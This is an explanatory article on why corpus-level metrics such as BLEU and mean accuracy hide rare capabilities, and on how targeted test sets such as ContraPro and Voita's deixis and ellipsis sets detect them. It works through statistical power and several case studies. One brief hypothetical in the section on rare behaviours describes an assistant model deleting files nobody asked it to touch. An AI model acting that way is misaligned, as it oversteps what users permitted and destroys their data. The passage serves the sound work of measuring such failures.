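# Measuring rare capabilities: why corpus-level metrics miss them and how targeted test sets work

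## What corpus-level metrics measure, and what makes a capability rare

A corpus-level metric is a single automatic score for a system's output over a whole test corpus, usually a sample of ordinary text such as a few thousand sentences of news. Researchers use these scores to compare systems, track a system's development and decide whether a new method works. The scores are a poor guide to rare capabilities, which are those that only a small share of the corpus requires. If a translation system learns to pick the right German pronoun for an English "it", or loses that ability, its score will hardly change. The usual remedy is a targeted test set, in which every item tests one chosen capability. Linguists and engineers were writing such sets in the 1980s, well before most of today's metrics existed.

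### Scoring a system on ordinary text

Belinkov and Glass noted in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) that most benchmark datasets in language processing come from text corpora. These datasets therefore contain each feature of the language at roughly its natural frequency, which makes them suitable for estimating how a system will do on average on more text of the same kind. In machine translation, the best-known corpora come from WMT, an annual conference whose organisers release fresh source texts, collect translations from competing systems and rank them. Popescu-Belis reported in a review of the field, *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), that most people who proposed a new neural model evaluated it with the BLEU metric on WMT data.

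BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, compares a system's translation with a reference, a translation that a human made beforehand. The comparison runs over n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the scoring program counts how many n-grams of the output also occur in the reference, giving credit for a repeated n-gram no more often than the reference repeats it, and divides by the number of n-grams in the output. The result is the n-gram precision pₙ. A system could reach high precision by writing only the few words it was sure of, so a brevity penalty BP lowers the score of output that is shorter than the reference. With c for the length of the output and r for the length of the reference:

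BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4), where BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

The fourth root makes this a geometric mean, so a low precision at any one n lowers the whole score. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the English text is "Where is the table? It is in the kitchen." and the reference for the second sentence is "Er steht in der Küche." The German word for table, *Tisch*, is masculine, so "it" has to be *er*. A system that writes "Es steht in der Küche." gets the pronoun wrong. Counting the full stop as a word, its output matches 5 of 6 single words, 4 of 5 pairs, 3 of 4 triples and 2 of 3 four-word sequences, for a score of 76. Another system writes "Er befindet sich in der Küche.", a correct translation with a different verb, and scores 43. The score measures overlap with the reference's wording, and the wrong pronoun reduces that overlap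 less than the different verb does.

Those are scores for a single sentence. Over a corpus, the program adds up all the matches and n-grams before it divides, so a long output weighs more than a short one. As an extreme example, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, took the output of a Japanese-to-English system from WMT 2020, which had a BLEU score of 25.5, and changed only the last sentence. The score stayed at 25.5 when they replaced that sentence with an empty line, but fell to 18.7 when they replaced it with one token repeated ten thousand times.

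For a language model there is no reference to match. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and perplexity measures how well those probabilities fit a test text. The evaluator takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that in fact came next, averages over all T tokens and takes the exponential:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) )

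If a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens, and a lower perplexity would mean it predicted the text better.

Mean accuracy is simpler: on a test whose items have right answers, it is the share of items that the system gets right.

A learned metric replaces n-gram matching with a neural network that predicts the score a human judge would give a translation. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of the best known, which takes the source sentence, the translation and the reference as input. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) describes a variant that omits the reference.

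Each of these scores covers the whole corpus, and none gives a sentence, token or question extra weight for the capability it tests. A phenomenon, meaning an input feature that requires a capability, therefore affects each score roughly in proportion to its frequency f, the share of items or tokens in which it occurs.

Translation researchers relied heavily on BLEU. Marie and colleagues surveyed 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems and found that 98.8% reported BLEU scores. In 74.3% of the papers, BLEU was used without another metric or a human evaluation, and for 2019 and 2020 alone the figure was 82.1%. Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics over the same decade, but nobody adopted most of them. The survey excluded metrics aimed at one aspect of quality, such as pronoun translation, so some of the BLEU-only papers may also have included a targeted test.

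Practice has since changed, with *COMET-poly* (2025) describing a general shift from rule-based metrics to learned ones. The organisers of WMT treat any automatic ranking as provisional. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that re-rank their own candidate translations, and said that the official ranking would rest on human evaluation. For the following year, WMT (2026) planned to have human judges evaluate every submitted system apart from obvious outliers. Human judges avoid the faults of n-gram matching, but they still read only the sentences in the sample. The organisers also moved to more complex source texts, as Kocmi reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025), but a harder general sample may contain no more instances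 of a given phenomenon than an easy one.

### Rare occasions and rare outputs

In the kitchen example, the occasion for using the capability is rare. A German pronoun takes the grammatical gender of its noun, so "it" becomes *er* for a table, *sie* for a lamp and *es* for a book. The noun is often in an earlier sentence. Most sentences contain no such "it", so a system seldom has to make this choice. When it does, its probability of choosing the correct pronoun need not be small. A few hundred suitable passages are enough to tell whether that probability is, say, 40% or 95%.

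Other abilities and failings are rare behaviours, meaning outputs that a model seldom produces on ordinary inputs. For example, an assistant model might delete a file nobody asked it to touch once in every hundred thousand ordinary requests. The evaluator wants to know this rate, but it is harder to measure. The dangerous requests may have no visible feature that would let the evaluator collect them, and a random sample of a thousand requests would show no deletion 99 times out of 100. The evaluator can write prompts that make a deletion more likely, but this would measure the rate on those prompts, not the rate in ordinary use.

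A test of a rare capability estimates P(correct | phenomenon), where P(phenomenon) = f is small. A test of a rare behaviour estimates P(behaviour) over ordinary inputs, and that probability is itself small. If the behaviour has a known trigger, and only then, an evaluator can calculate its rate by multiplying how often the trigger occurs by how often the model shows the behaviour when it does. For example, a model might wrongly delete files only when a request mentions a backup. If one request in a thousand mentions a backup, and the model wrongly deletes files in one in a hundred of those cases, the overall rate is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in a hundred thousand. The evaluator can get the first factor from usage records and measure the second by testing the model on requests that mention backups.

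### Test suites before and after BLEU

When the occasion is rare, an evaluator can collect or write examples of it. Every item in a targeted test set contains the phenomenon, so f is 1. Such a set is also commonly called a "challenge set" or "diagnostic set", and an older name is "test suite". These terms overlap so much that the choice between them matters little.

The English word "but" is usually *aber* in German, except where it corrects a negative statement and must be *sondern*. *Challenge Test Sets for MT Evaluation* (Popović and Castilho, 2019) marks the conjunctions in a passage from the WMT 2019 test set, a news report about a shark attack in California. All three instances of "but" in the passage call for *aber*, so a system that had never learned *sondern* would translate them all correctly. The targeted set shown beside it, by contrast, has many sentences that require *sondern*,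 such as "Crime is not the reason but the consequence."

The first test suites were for systems that used hand-written grammar rules. Balkan, Arnold and Meijer (1994), in *Test Suites for Natural Language Processing*, called a 1987 suite from Hewlett-Packard perhaps the best known of its time. Like most early suites, it covered a single language. According to Balkan and colleagues, King and Falkedal (1990), in *Using Test Suites in Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, saw a need for bilingual suites that test particular translation problems. A standard example is the verb "like", whose French counterpart *plaire* reverses the roles, so "John likes Mary" becomes *Mary plaît à John*. King and Falkedal wanted separate sentences for testing how well a system analyses one language. These were to be easy to translate, so that a failure would point to the analysis.

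The largest effort of the period was TSNLP, which the European Commission funded from 1993 to 1996. *TSNLP*, by Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues, describes suites of roughly 5,000 items each for English, French and German. Each item was as short as possible, used a small vocabulary and isolated one phenomenon, such as agreement or negation. Almost two thirds of the items were deliberately ungrammatical. The writers made these by replacing, adding, deleting or reordering elements of correct sentences. For example, they changed *L'ingénieur vient* ("the engineer is coming") to *L'ingénieur viens*, which has the verb in the wrong person. When the project tried its French items on a commercial grammar checker, the checker did well on agreement and badly on complementation, the question of which objects and clauses a word can take. A developer could see from these results what to work on, which an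 overall percentage would not have shown.

People who built test suites saw them as a complement to ordinary text. Balkan (1994), in *Test Suites*, recommended using them mainly to locate faults, and using corpora to measure overall performance on a type of text. Balkan also wanted weights linking each item to how often its phenomenon occurs in real text, and thought a suite without them much less useful. Balkan and colleagues conceded that some of the constructions in a suite might never occur in real life. They also thought the method awkward for phenomena that depend on context, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, which needs a sequence of sentences. Pronouns later became a popular subject of targeted testing nonetheless, as in Müller and colleagues' large English-to-German pronoun set of 2018.

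Test suites fell out of use in the early 2000s. Translation systems had begun to learn statistically from large collections of translated text, and BLEU could score them within seconds, at no cost once a reference translation existed. Belinkov and Glass speculate that large-scale quantitative evaluation of this kind displaced the suites. Popović and Castilho offer another probable reason: a statistical system's errors depend so much on its training data and settings that a grammatical failure supports few general conclusions. The explanations are compatible, but only the second seems to account for why diagnosing failures became less useful. In a rule-based system, developers could often trace a failed item to a faulty rule and rewrite it, but a statistical system had no such rule.

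Neural machine translation revived interest in test suites. According to Popescu-Belis, neural systems overtook statistical ones at WMT in 2016, and the large online translation services had switched by about the end of that year. The output was now fluent, and its remaining errors often involved a single word. Isabelle, Cherry and Foster predicted in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017) that BLEU and similar metrics would lose their effectiveness as neural systems improved, because surface matching is insensitive to subtle differences. The Chinese-to-English results from WMT 2020, which Marie and colleagues rescored, support this prediction. The top four BLEU scores were 36.9, 36.8, 36.6 and 36.6, and the system that human judges ranked first was the last of the four.

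WMT added a sub-task for test suites in 2018, in which research groups supply their own targeted items for the competing systems to translate. WMT included the sub-task again in 2026, and its call (WMT, 2026) explicitly allowed contributors to use large language models both to create a suite and to evaluate the answers.

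## How infrequency shrinks a gain and hides it in noise

For a score that averages over items, a line of algebra gives the exact effect of a rare capability. Suppose a system is right on a share a of the items that contain the phenomenon and on a share b of all the others. With f for the frequency of the phenomenon, its mean accuracy is

M = f × a + (1 − f) × b

A new version of the system then changes accuracy by d on the items with the phenomenon and by e on the rest. The corpus is the same, so f is the same, and the mean changes by

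ΔM = f × d + (1 − f) × e

If nothing changes elsewhere, e is zero and the mean changes by f × d, so the phenomenon's low frequency dilutes the gain. For example, if a phenomenon occurs in 1% of items and a new version raises accuracy on it from 40% to 80%, the mean rises by 0.01 × 40, or 0.4 points. In a corpus of 2,000 items, 20 contain the phenomenon, and the new version gets 16 of them right instead of 8.

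The identity also limits how much the phenomenon can change the mean. Accuracy on the phenomenon can change by at most 100 points, so the mean can change by at most f × 100 points as a result. If a system went from getting every case in our 1% right to getting every one wrong, it would lose one point overall, and someone who saw only the overall score could not tell this from a slight decline on everything.

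### Gains and losses that cancel

The second term of the identity has a weight of 0.99 in the example, so a small change on the other items can affect the overall score as much as a large change on the phenomenon. Suppose the new version's accuracy on the other 99% of items falls by half a point for some unrelated reason. This lowers the overall score by 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.495 points, which more than cancels the gain of 0.4. In the corpus of 2,000 items, the new version gains eight correct answers on the phenomenon and loses about ten elsewhere, so its overall score drops by about 0.1 points even though its accuracy on the phenomenon has doubled.

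Cancellation on this scale is common, at least in model compression. Developers often quantize a language model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, and then report that accuracy has barely changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual answers behind such reports and found many "flips", answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, with roughly equal numbers in each direction. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) counted flips across 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median share of items that flipped was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 of the comparisons the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right.

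Singh also compared two compression methods by applying each to the same model and testing on 1,000 grade-school maths problems. The accuracies were 0.58 points apart. Between the two, 9.1% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Both methods use a small sample of text to calibrate the compression, and in five of eight such comparisons, drawing a different sample changed which method did better.

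Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that flips often occur even when nobody has compressed the model, because rounding errors differ between computers and between batches of requests. They are right that a flip count is not evidence of damage, but it does show that an unchanged average can hide large changes in both directions. A rare capability could be among the things that changed, and checking would require knowing which items call for it.

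To make claims of "no loss" more rigorous, Singh proposes declaring a margin in advance, such as ±2 points, and testing whether the true difference lies inside it. None of the 16 published claims in Singh's audit came with a declared margin. Declaring one would be an improvement, but a margin on the mean protects only common abilities. By the ceiling above, a model could completely lose a capability that 1% of the items require, and this would lower its mean by at most one point, well within the margin.

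### The noise in a comparison of two systems

The arithmetic so far has ignored the fact that the corpus is a sample. Another 2,000 items of the same kind would give a somewhat different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating test questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. We then have to judge whether the observed difference is large compared with the differences that chance would produce.

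Both systems usually answer the same items, which helps. McNemar noticed in 1947 that only the items on which the two outcomes differ carry information about which proportion is higher. Call the items that only the new system gets right gains, and those that only the old one gets right losses. If the systems were equally good, each changed item would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss, and the net result of k tosses has a standard deviation of √k. The test statistic is therefore

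z = (gains − losses) / √(gains + losses)

Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 items change outcome. Ten of these contain the phenomenon, with nine gains and one loss. The other 90 are unrelated to it and happen to split evenly into 45 gains and 45 losses. That makes 54 gains and 46 losses in total, so z is 8/√100, or 0.8. By convention, researchers call a difference significant at the 5% level if z is at least 1.96 in either direction.

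Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect that really exists, and researchers usually want at least 80%. Here it is about 13%, and on about one corpus in five the old system would score higher than the new one. With 2,000 items, the difference must reach 0.98 points to be significant, so any significant gain would be more than twice the true gain of 0.4 points. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with 500 items, a true gain of 2 points and systems that agree on 90% of items. Power is about 25%, and a significant result exaggerates the gain by a factor of 1.9 on average.

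The same calculation works for any frequency. Let c be the share of items that change outcome. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, derive the variance of the difference on a single item, which is c minus the square of the mean difference. For a rare phenomenon the square is negligible (0.000016 against 0.05 in the example), which leaves

z ≈ f × d × √n / √c

For 80% power at the 5% level, the expected z has to be 1.96 + 0.84, so the number of items needed is

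n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × c / (f × d)²

With c = 0.05 and f × d = 0.004, this comes to about 24,500 items. The required corpus size is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency, so if the phenomenon occurred in one item in a thousand and c stayed the same, the corpus would need almost 2.5 million items.

Setting c at 0.05 rather favors the general corpus. *PolyRoute* (2026), a test of how well systems route requests in twelve languages, reports that its five best fine-tuned systems disagreed on 3.6% of items on average. Singh's compressed models disagreed with their originals on a median of 12% of items. Separately developed models differ more. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, for two models of similar accuracy p, the variance of the difference between their scores on an item is usually close to p(1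 − p). That would make c about 0.16 at an accuracy of 80%, and 0.25 at 50%. The table applies the formula to these values, assuming a true gain of 0.4 points throughout.

| Comparison | Share of items that change outcome (c) | Items needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Top systems in *PolyRoute* | 0.036 | 17,700 |
| Worked example | 0.05 | 24,500 |
| Compressed model and original, median in Singh | 0.12 | 58,900 |
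| Two models at 80% accuracy, by Wang's rule | 0.16 | 78,500 |
| Two models at 50% accuracy, by Wang's rule | 0.25 | 122,600 |

Few test sets are that large. Card and colleagues estimated the smallest improvement over the best systems of 2020 that each of nine standard language-understanding test sets could detect with 80% power. The estimate was 1.02 points for a set of 1,821 film-review sentences, while papers that claimed a new record on that set reported an average improvement of 0.57 points. Only one of the nine, a set of 390,965 question pairs, could have detected a gain of 0.4 points. Miller's rule of thumb is that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions, but it was derived for a difference of 3 points. Under the same assumptions, detecting a 0.4-point difference would take about 54,500 questions.

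Two methods can reduce the noise without adding items to the corpus. The first is to compare results item by item. In the example, this paired comparison has a standard error of 0.5 points on 2,000 items, while comparing only the two overall accuracies, both near 80%, would give a standard error of about 1.3 points. The second is to run each question several times and average the results. This helps with language models that choose their words partly at random, and so can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Averaging removes much of this noise, which Wang found is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduced it to between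 2 and 4.

Comparisons between nearly identical models can also detect quite small effects. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes two changes to a system that answers questions about videos. One raised accuracy by 3.5 points and the other by 3.0, but the second changed far fewer answers, so its gain was stronger evidence at the same number of questions. Kübler and colleagues found that a one-sided version of McNemar's test could attribute drops as small as 0.3% to real damage from compression. A difference of 0.4 points can therefore sometimes be detected. But a significant change in the mean does not show which ability caused it, and none of these techniques corrects for cancellation.

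### Why a few dozen targeted items can be enough

On a targeted test set, f is 1, so the difference is the full 40 points. More items also change outcome, because the two systems differ on this material. In the example, half the items change, so c = 0.5. The formula then gives 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.4², or about 25 items, compared with a thousand times as many for a general corpus.

Dilution does not explain the whole factor of a thousand, because dilution alone does not weaken a paired test. Kübler and colleagues show that deleting the items on which both systems have the same outcome leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged, because the larger difference is cancelled by the smaller sample. If the 1,980 other items in our corpus had not changed, the mean would still have risen by only 0.4 points, but with nine gains and one loss z would have been 8/√10, or 2.5, which is significant. The 90 unrelated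 changes among those items reduced z to 0.8.

The factor of a thousand has two parts. A factor of 100 comes from rarity, since a researcher has to run 100 general items to get one relevant item. The other factor of ten comes from unrelated changes, which make the total number of changes ten times the number on relevant items. If someone has labelled the 20 relevant items in the general corpus, scoring them separately removes the unrelated changes and brings z back to 2.5, but the sample is still limited to those 20 items. A targeted set also excludes the unrelated changes, and it can include more relevant items.

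The figure of 25 items assumes, among other things, a 40-point gain in accuracy on the phenomenon. If the gain were 10 points and half the items still changed outcome, the set would need about 390 items. *PolyRoute* has only about 26 items in each language. By its calculation, if a quarter of the items changed outcome, two systems would have to differ by 34 points for the difference to be significant at a stricter 1% level. The benchmark therefore does not rank systems by language.

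The formula also relies on the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for small samples. The error is small here, since an exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 25 items a power of about 82%. Measuring a system's accuracy precisely takes more data than detecting that it is better than another system. If the new system gets 20 of 25 items right, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from about 61% to 91%.

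In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the usual error bars, which assume a normal distribution, on simulated test results. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets were worse. When a model gets every question right, the usual interval has zero width, as if there were no uncertainty. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model. For comparing two models on the same small set of questions, only the Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage.

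A further assumption is that the items are independent, which they often are not. Several questions may concern the same passage, or a test writer may produce dozens of sentences from one template. A model that misreads the passage then gets several questions wrong. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on a reading test with many questions per passage. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, as if the test had about a ninth as many independent questions. This problem is especially likely in targeted sets, because a writer who wants many examples of one phenomenon tends to vary a few sentences. Twenty-five items written from five templates may therefore provide little more information than five independent items.

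### What BLEU does differently

The identity holds only loosely for BLEU, which is not an average over items. A word in the middle of a sentence belongs to one single-word match, two pairs, three triples and four four-word sequences, so getting it wrong can remove up to ten matches. Suppose a word makes up a share w of a system's output and matches the reference about as often as other words do. If the system starts getting that word wrong everywhere, each precision pₙ falls by roughly n × w of its value. The geometric mean averages these proportional losses, and the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, so BLEU falls by about 2.5 × w of its value. The loss is still diluted by the word's rarity, but it is about 2.5 times as large as it would be in a plain average. If a pronoun accounts for 1% of the words and a system with a score of 30 starts to get every one of them wrong, the score drops to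 about 29.25.

Conversely, if the reference has *Sofa* and the system wrote *Couch*, changing *Couch* to *Tisch* ("table") doesn't lower the score, because *Couch* didn't match the reference either.

Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, measured such effects on image captions. Their test set had 5,000 images, each with five captions by different people. They scored the first caption against the other four as if a system had written it, then changed particular words wherever they appeared and scored it again. In most runs they replaced the words with a placeholder, and in one they replaced every "woman" with "man". Besides BLEU, they computed METEOR, which also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, and BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare words by their meaning in context.

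| Change to the captions | Share of words changed | BLEU | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 19.96 | 24.41 | 0.551 |
| "woman" becomes "man" | 0.54% | 19.63 | 24.15 | 0.549 |
| Placeholder for "people" | 0.61% | 19.53 | 24.24 | 0.547 |
| Placeholder for all words seen fewer than 30 times in training | 1.44% | 19.80 | 24.25 | 0.543 |
| Placeholder for "a" | 16.7% | 9.20 | 20.03 | 0.480 |
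| Placeholder for random content words | 16.7% | 13.63 | 19.58 | 0.413 |

(For the runs with "people", "a" and random words, the starting BLEU was 19.95.)

Calling every woman a man would be a serious fault in a system, but it would lower the score by only a third of a BLEU point. That is the worst case for that word, because every instance was replaced. A system that made the mistake half the time would lose about half as much. By contrast, removing every "a", which hardly affects the meaning, cut the score by more than half.

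For the rest of the BLEU column, the rule of 2.5 × w predicts a fall of 1.4% for "woman", and the score fell by 1.7%. For the rare words it predicts 3.6%, but the score fell by only 0.8%. As in the *Couch* example, the likely reason is that four other people describing the same picture seldom chose the same unusual word, so most of the rare words had matched nothing to begin with. Rare words therefore count for even less in BLEU than their frequency suggests.

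The other two metrics fell further when random content words were removed than when "a" was, while BLEU did the reverse. Yet changing "woman" to "man" moved BERTScore by only 0.002. Even when a metric scores each word well, averaging over all of them can dilute the effect of a single error. Caglayan and colleagues concluded that targeted tests are much more reliable for such cases, including pronoun translation.

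They did not estimate how much of a BLEU difference could be due to chance, but Card and colleagues did so for translation. Their method swaps two systems' outputs one sentence at a time and records how much the difference in BLEU changes. In four comparisons between English-to-German systems, 81% to 91% of the swaps changed the difference. This share is the counterpart of c, and it is very large. Because BLEU is so sensitive to wording, a test set of 2,000 sentences has only about a 75% chance of detecting a true difference of one BLEU point. To detect a third of a point, about the size of the "woman" effect, with 80% power, a comparison this noisy would need roughly ten times as many sentences.

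Adding test sentences would not settle whether so small a difference means anything. Researchers have often defended BLEU by its high correlation with human judgements, but that correlation depends on which systems are compared. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) re-examined the WMT 2019 results and found that part of the correlation came from a few very bad systems, which any metric can identify. For English to Kazakh, the correlation between BLEU and human scores fell from 0.85 over eleven systems to 0.58 without the two outliers.

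## Pronouns and consistency in translation, measured both ways

Caglayan and colleagues damaged their captions deliberately, so they knew what a good metric should detect. Two studies from 2018 and 2019 instead compared real translation systems, using both BLEU and targeted test sets, and the two measurements disagreed widely. The systems were context-aware, meaning they used neighbouring sentences as well as the one they were translating. Most neural systems of the time translated each sentence alone. Developers had little reason to change this, because adding context raised BLEU only slightly and required a good deal of computation.

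### Twelve thousand translations of "it"

*A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) describes ContraPro, a set of sentences from film and television subtitles in which the English "it" becomes *er*, *sie* or *es* in German. One program matched each English word with its German translation, parsers labelled the parts of speech, and coreference programs linked each pronoun to its antecedent, the noun it stands for. The researchers kept a sentence pair only if "it" was matched with one of the three German pronouns, both pronouns were linked to antecedents, and the two antecedents were translations of each other. These filters removed most candidates, but looser ones would have let through too many of the programs' mistakes. For *es* the researchers relied on the English links, because the German program did not resolve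 that pronoun. They drew 4,000 sentences at random for each pronoun, 12,000 in all.

Each item also has two wrong translations, which differ from the right one in the pronoun. In one item, the "It" in "It could get tangled in your hair" refers to a bat. The German word, *Fledermaus*, is feminine, so the right translation begins with *Sie* and the wrong ones with *Er* and *Es*. If a possessive elsewhere in the sentence had to agree with the pronoun, the researchers changed that too, because otherwise the wrong translation would be ungrammatical and easy to reject. The system under test assigns a probability to each version, and the item counts as correct if the right version gets the highest, so guessing would score 33%. A system that passes might still write a different pronoun when translating freely.

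Müller and colleagues trained all their systems on the same 5.8 million sentence pairs. The table shows five of these systems. Some are recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, and others are Transformers, the newer design used in today's language models.

| System | Pronoun accuracy | BLEU, 2017 news | BLEU, 2018 news | BLEU, pronoun sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, no context | 44% | 23.0 | 33.7 | 19.4 |
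| Recurrent, previous sentence in both languages | 52% | 23.1 | 33.1 | 19.3 |
| Recurrent, best with context | 60% | 24.2 | 34.1 | 20.1 |
| Transformer, no context | 47% | 24.6 | 35.4 | 21.1 |
| Transformer, previous English sentence | 49% | 25.3 | 36.5 | 21.7 |

(The Transformer BLEU scores ignore capital letters, so they are not comparable with the recurrent ones.)

The best recurrent system gained 16 points in accuracy, but only 1.2 and 0.4 BLEU on the two news sets. By Card and colleagues' estimates, a gain of 0.4 BLEU could easily be noise. The system in the second row gained 8 points in accuracy but lost 0.6 BLEU on the 2018 news set.

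The last column is more surprising. BLEU rose by only 0.7 even though every sentence there contains the phenomenon, because BLEU still averages over words. *Diving Deep into Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation* (Huo, Herold and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 11 words in these sentences, so the pronoun is about one word in eleven. By the earlier rule of 2.5 × w, getting an extra 16% of the pronouns right should raise the score by 2.5 × 0.16/11, or 3.6% of its value, which is 0.7 points. The exact agreement is partly luck. The same rule predicts a gain of 0.35 for the system in the second row, which actually lost 0.1, presumably because its wording changed in other ways. A targeted test therefore needs a score that measures the right word, as well as the right sentences.

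The Transformer with context shows the opposite problem. It gained 0.7 and 1.1 BLEU on the news sets, but only two points in pronoun accuracy. Almost none of that came from using the previous sentence. Accuracy rose from 38% to 39% where the antecedent was one sentence back, and from 70% to 75% where it was in the same sentence. On the pronoun sentences, its BLEU gain was 0.6, while the best recurrent system gained 0.8 if we also ignore capitals. Anyone comparing those gains would conclude that the two systems had improved about equally on pronouns.

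The overall accuracy figure also averages over large differences between pronouns. Without context, the recurrent system was right on 85% of the *es* items, 31% of the *sie* items and 17% of the *er* items. It mostly defaulted to *es*, which is the translation of "it" about a third of the time in the training data, compared with 8% for *sie* and 6% for *er*. The best system reached 87%, 48% and 45%, so nearly all of its gain was on the two less common pronouns, and it still got more than half of those items wrong. Because the test set contains equal numbers of all three pronouns, the 16-point overall gain is also larger than one should expect on ordinary text.

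Accuracy also varied with the distance to the antecedent. For the 7,075 items whose antecedent is in the previous sentence, the best system raised accuracy from 38% to 58%. It scored 75% on the 442 items whose antecedent is more than three sentences back, although it received only one earlier sentence. A system that always answered *es* would also score 75% on those items, because 331 of them call for *es*. At shorter distances, a real clue is sometimes available. In "What's with the door? It won't open. Is it locked?", the door is two sentences before the last "it", but the German for the middle sentence already contains *sie*.

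### Sentences that are good only on their own

Wrong pronouns tend to differ from the reference translation, but some errors don't, because they lie in how two sentences fit together. In *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) studied how common these errors are. They trained a Transformer on six million English–Russian subtitle pairs, used it to translate 2,000 pairs of consecutive sentences one sentence at a time, and asked people to judge the translations in two stages. The judges first saw each sentence alone. If both translations were good, they then saw the two together and marked the pair as bad only if no further context could have made it acceptable.

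Everything was fine in 82% of the pairs, and at least one sentence was bad by itself in 11%. In the remaining 7%, or 140 pairs, each sentence was good by itself but the two were bad together. These were two in five of the faulty pairs, and an evaluation of single sentences would have missed all of them.

Three phenomena accounted for 80% of the 140:

- Deixis (37%) covers words whose meaning depends on the situation, such as "I" and "you". Russian has an informal and a formal "you", and the system often switched between them while addressing the same person.
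- Ellipsis (29%) is the omission of words that the listener can supply. In "you saw what happened. We all did", Russian needs a verb in place of "did", and the system chose one meaning "wanted".
- Lexical cohesion (14%) here means repeating a name or phrase in the same form. The system called Julia *Dzhuliya* in one sentence and *Yuliya* in the next.

Pronouns with a wrong antecedent made up only 6% of the errors, or about eight pairs in 2,000. Even deixis accounted for only about 52 pairs. With errors this rare, dilution alone would leave a corpus-level metric almost unchanged.

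Voita and colleagues point out a further problem with measuring consistency, which is unrelated to rarity. Suppose the reference calls Julia *Yuliya* twice. A system that picks between two forms at random each time will match the reference once on average. If it learns to be consistent but still picks the form at random, it will match either twice or not at all, which is still once on average. Its average number of single-word matches would stay the same even if every sentence in the corpus contained a name. A larger test set would only give a more precise estimate of that unchanged average.

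The researchers therefore made contrastive sets for the three phenomena, with 3,000 items for deixis, 2,000 for lexical cohesion and 1,000 for ellipsis. Half of the ellipsis items test the form of a noun phrase, and half test the choice of the missing verb. Every wrong version is plausible on its own and wrong only in context.

The deixis set includes each passage twice, once with informal address throughout and once with formal address throughout. The wrong version of each switches the form of address in the last sentence. A system that reads only that sentence will prefer the same form both times, so it must score exactly 50%. The researchers removed passages with clues such as "officer" or "honey", which would make one form the obvious choice. Russian speakers also checked whether both versions sounded natural, and the researchers left out the 5.5% of passages that failed.

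The comparison covered a Transformer without context, a Transformer that translated several sentences joined together, the best recurrent design from Müller and colleagues, and a new two-pass system. The two-pass system translates each sentence alone, then revises the draft using up to three earlier sentences and their translations.

| System | BLEU | Deixis | Lexical cohesion | Ellipsis, noun form | Ellipsis, verb |
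|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 32.40 | 50.0% | 45.9% | 53.0% | 28.4% |
| Joined sentences | 31.56 | 83.5% | 47.5% | 76.2% | 76.6% |
| Recurrent, with context | 26.68 | 60.9% | 48.9% | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| Two-pass | 32.38 | 81.6% | 58.1% | 72.2% | 80.0% |

The system with the highest BLEU is the worst in all four of the other columns. The two-pass system has nearly the same BLEU but beats it by 12 to 52 points in those columns. The recurrent system's low BLEU probably reflects worse translation overall, since it is a shallower network, and its consistency alone doesn't justify choosing it. But it still handled context better than a stronger system that had no access to context.

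### When to stop training

Developers usually train a system until its score on a held-out sample stops improving. For the two-pass system, BLEU levelled off after about 40,000 batches of training data, while accuracy on lexical cohesion was still climbing. A developer who watched only BLEU would have stopped there and ended up with a less consistent system. Voita and colleagues therefore set aside 500 deixis and 500 cohesion items to test the system during training, and stopped only when BLEU and the targeted scores had all levelled off.

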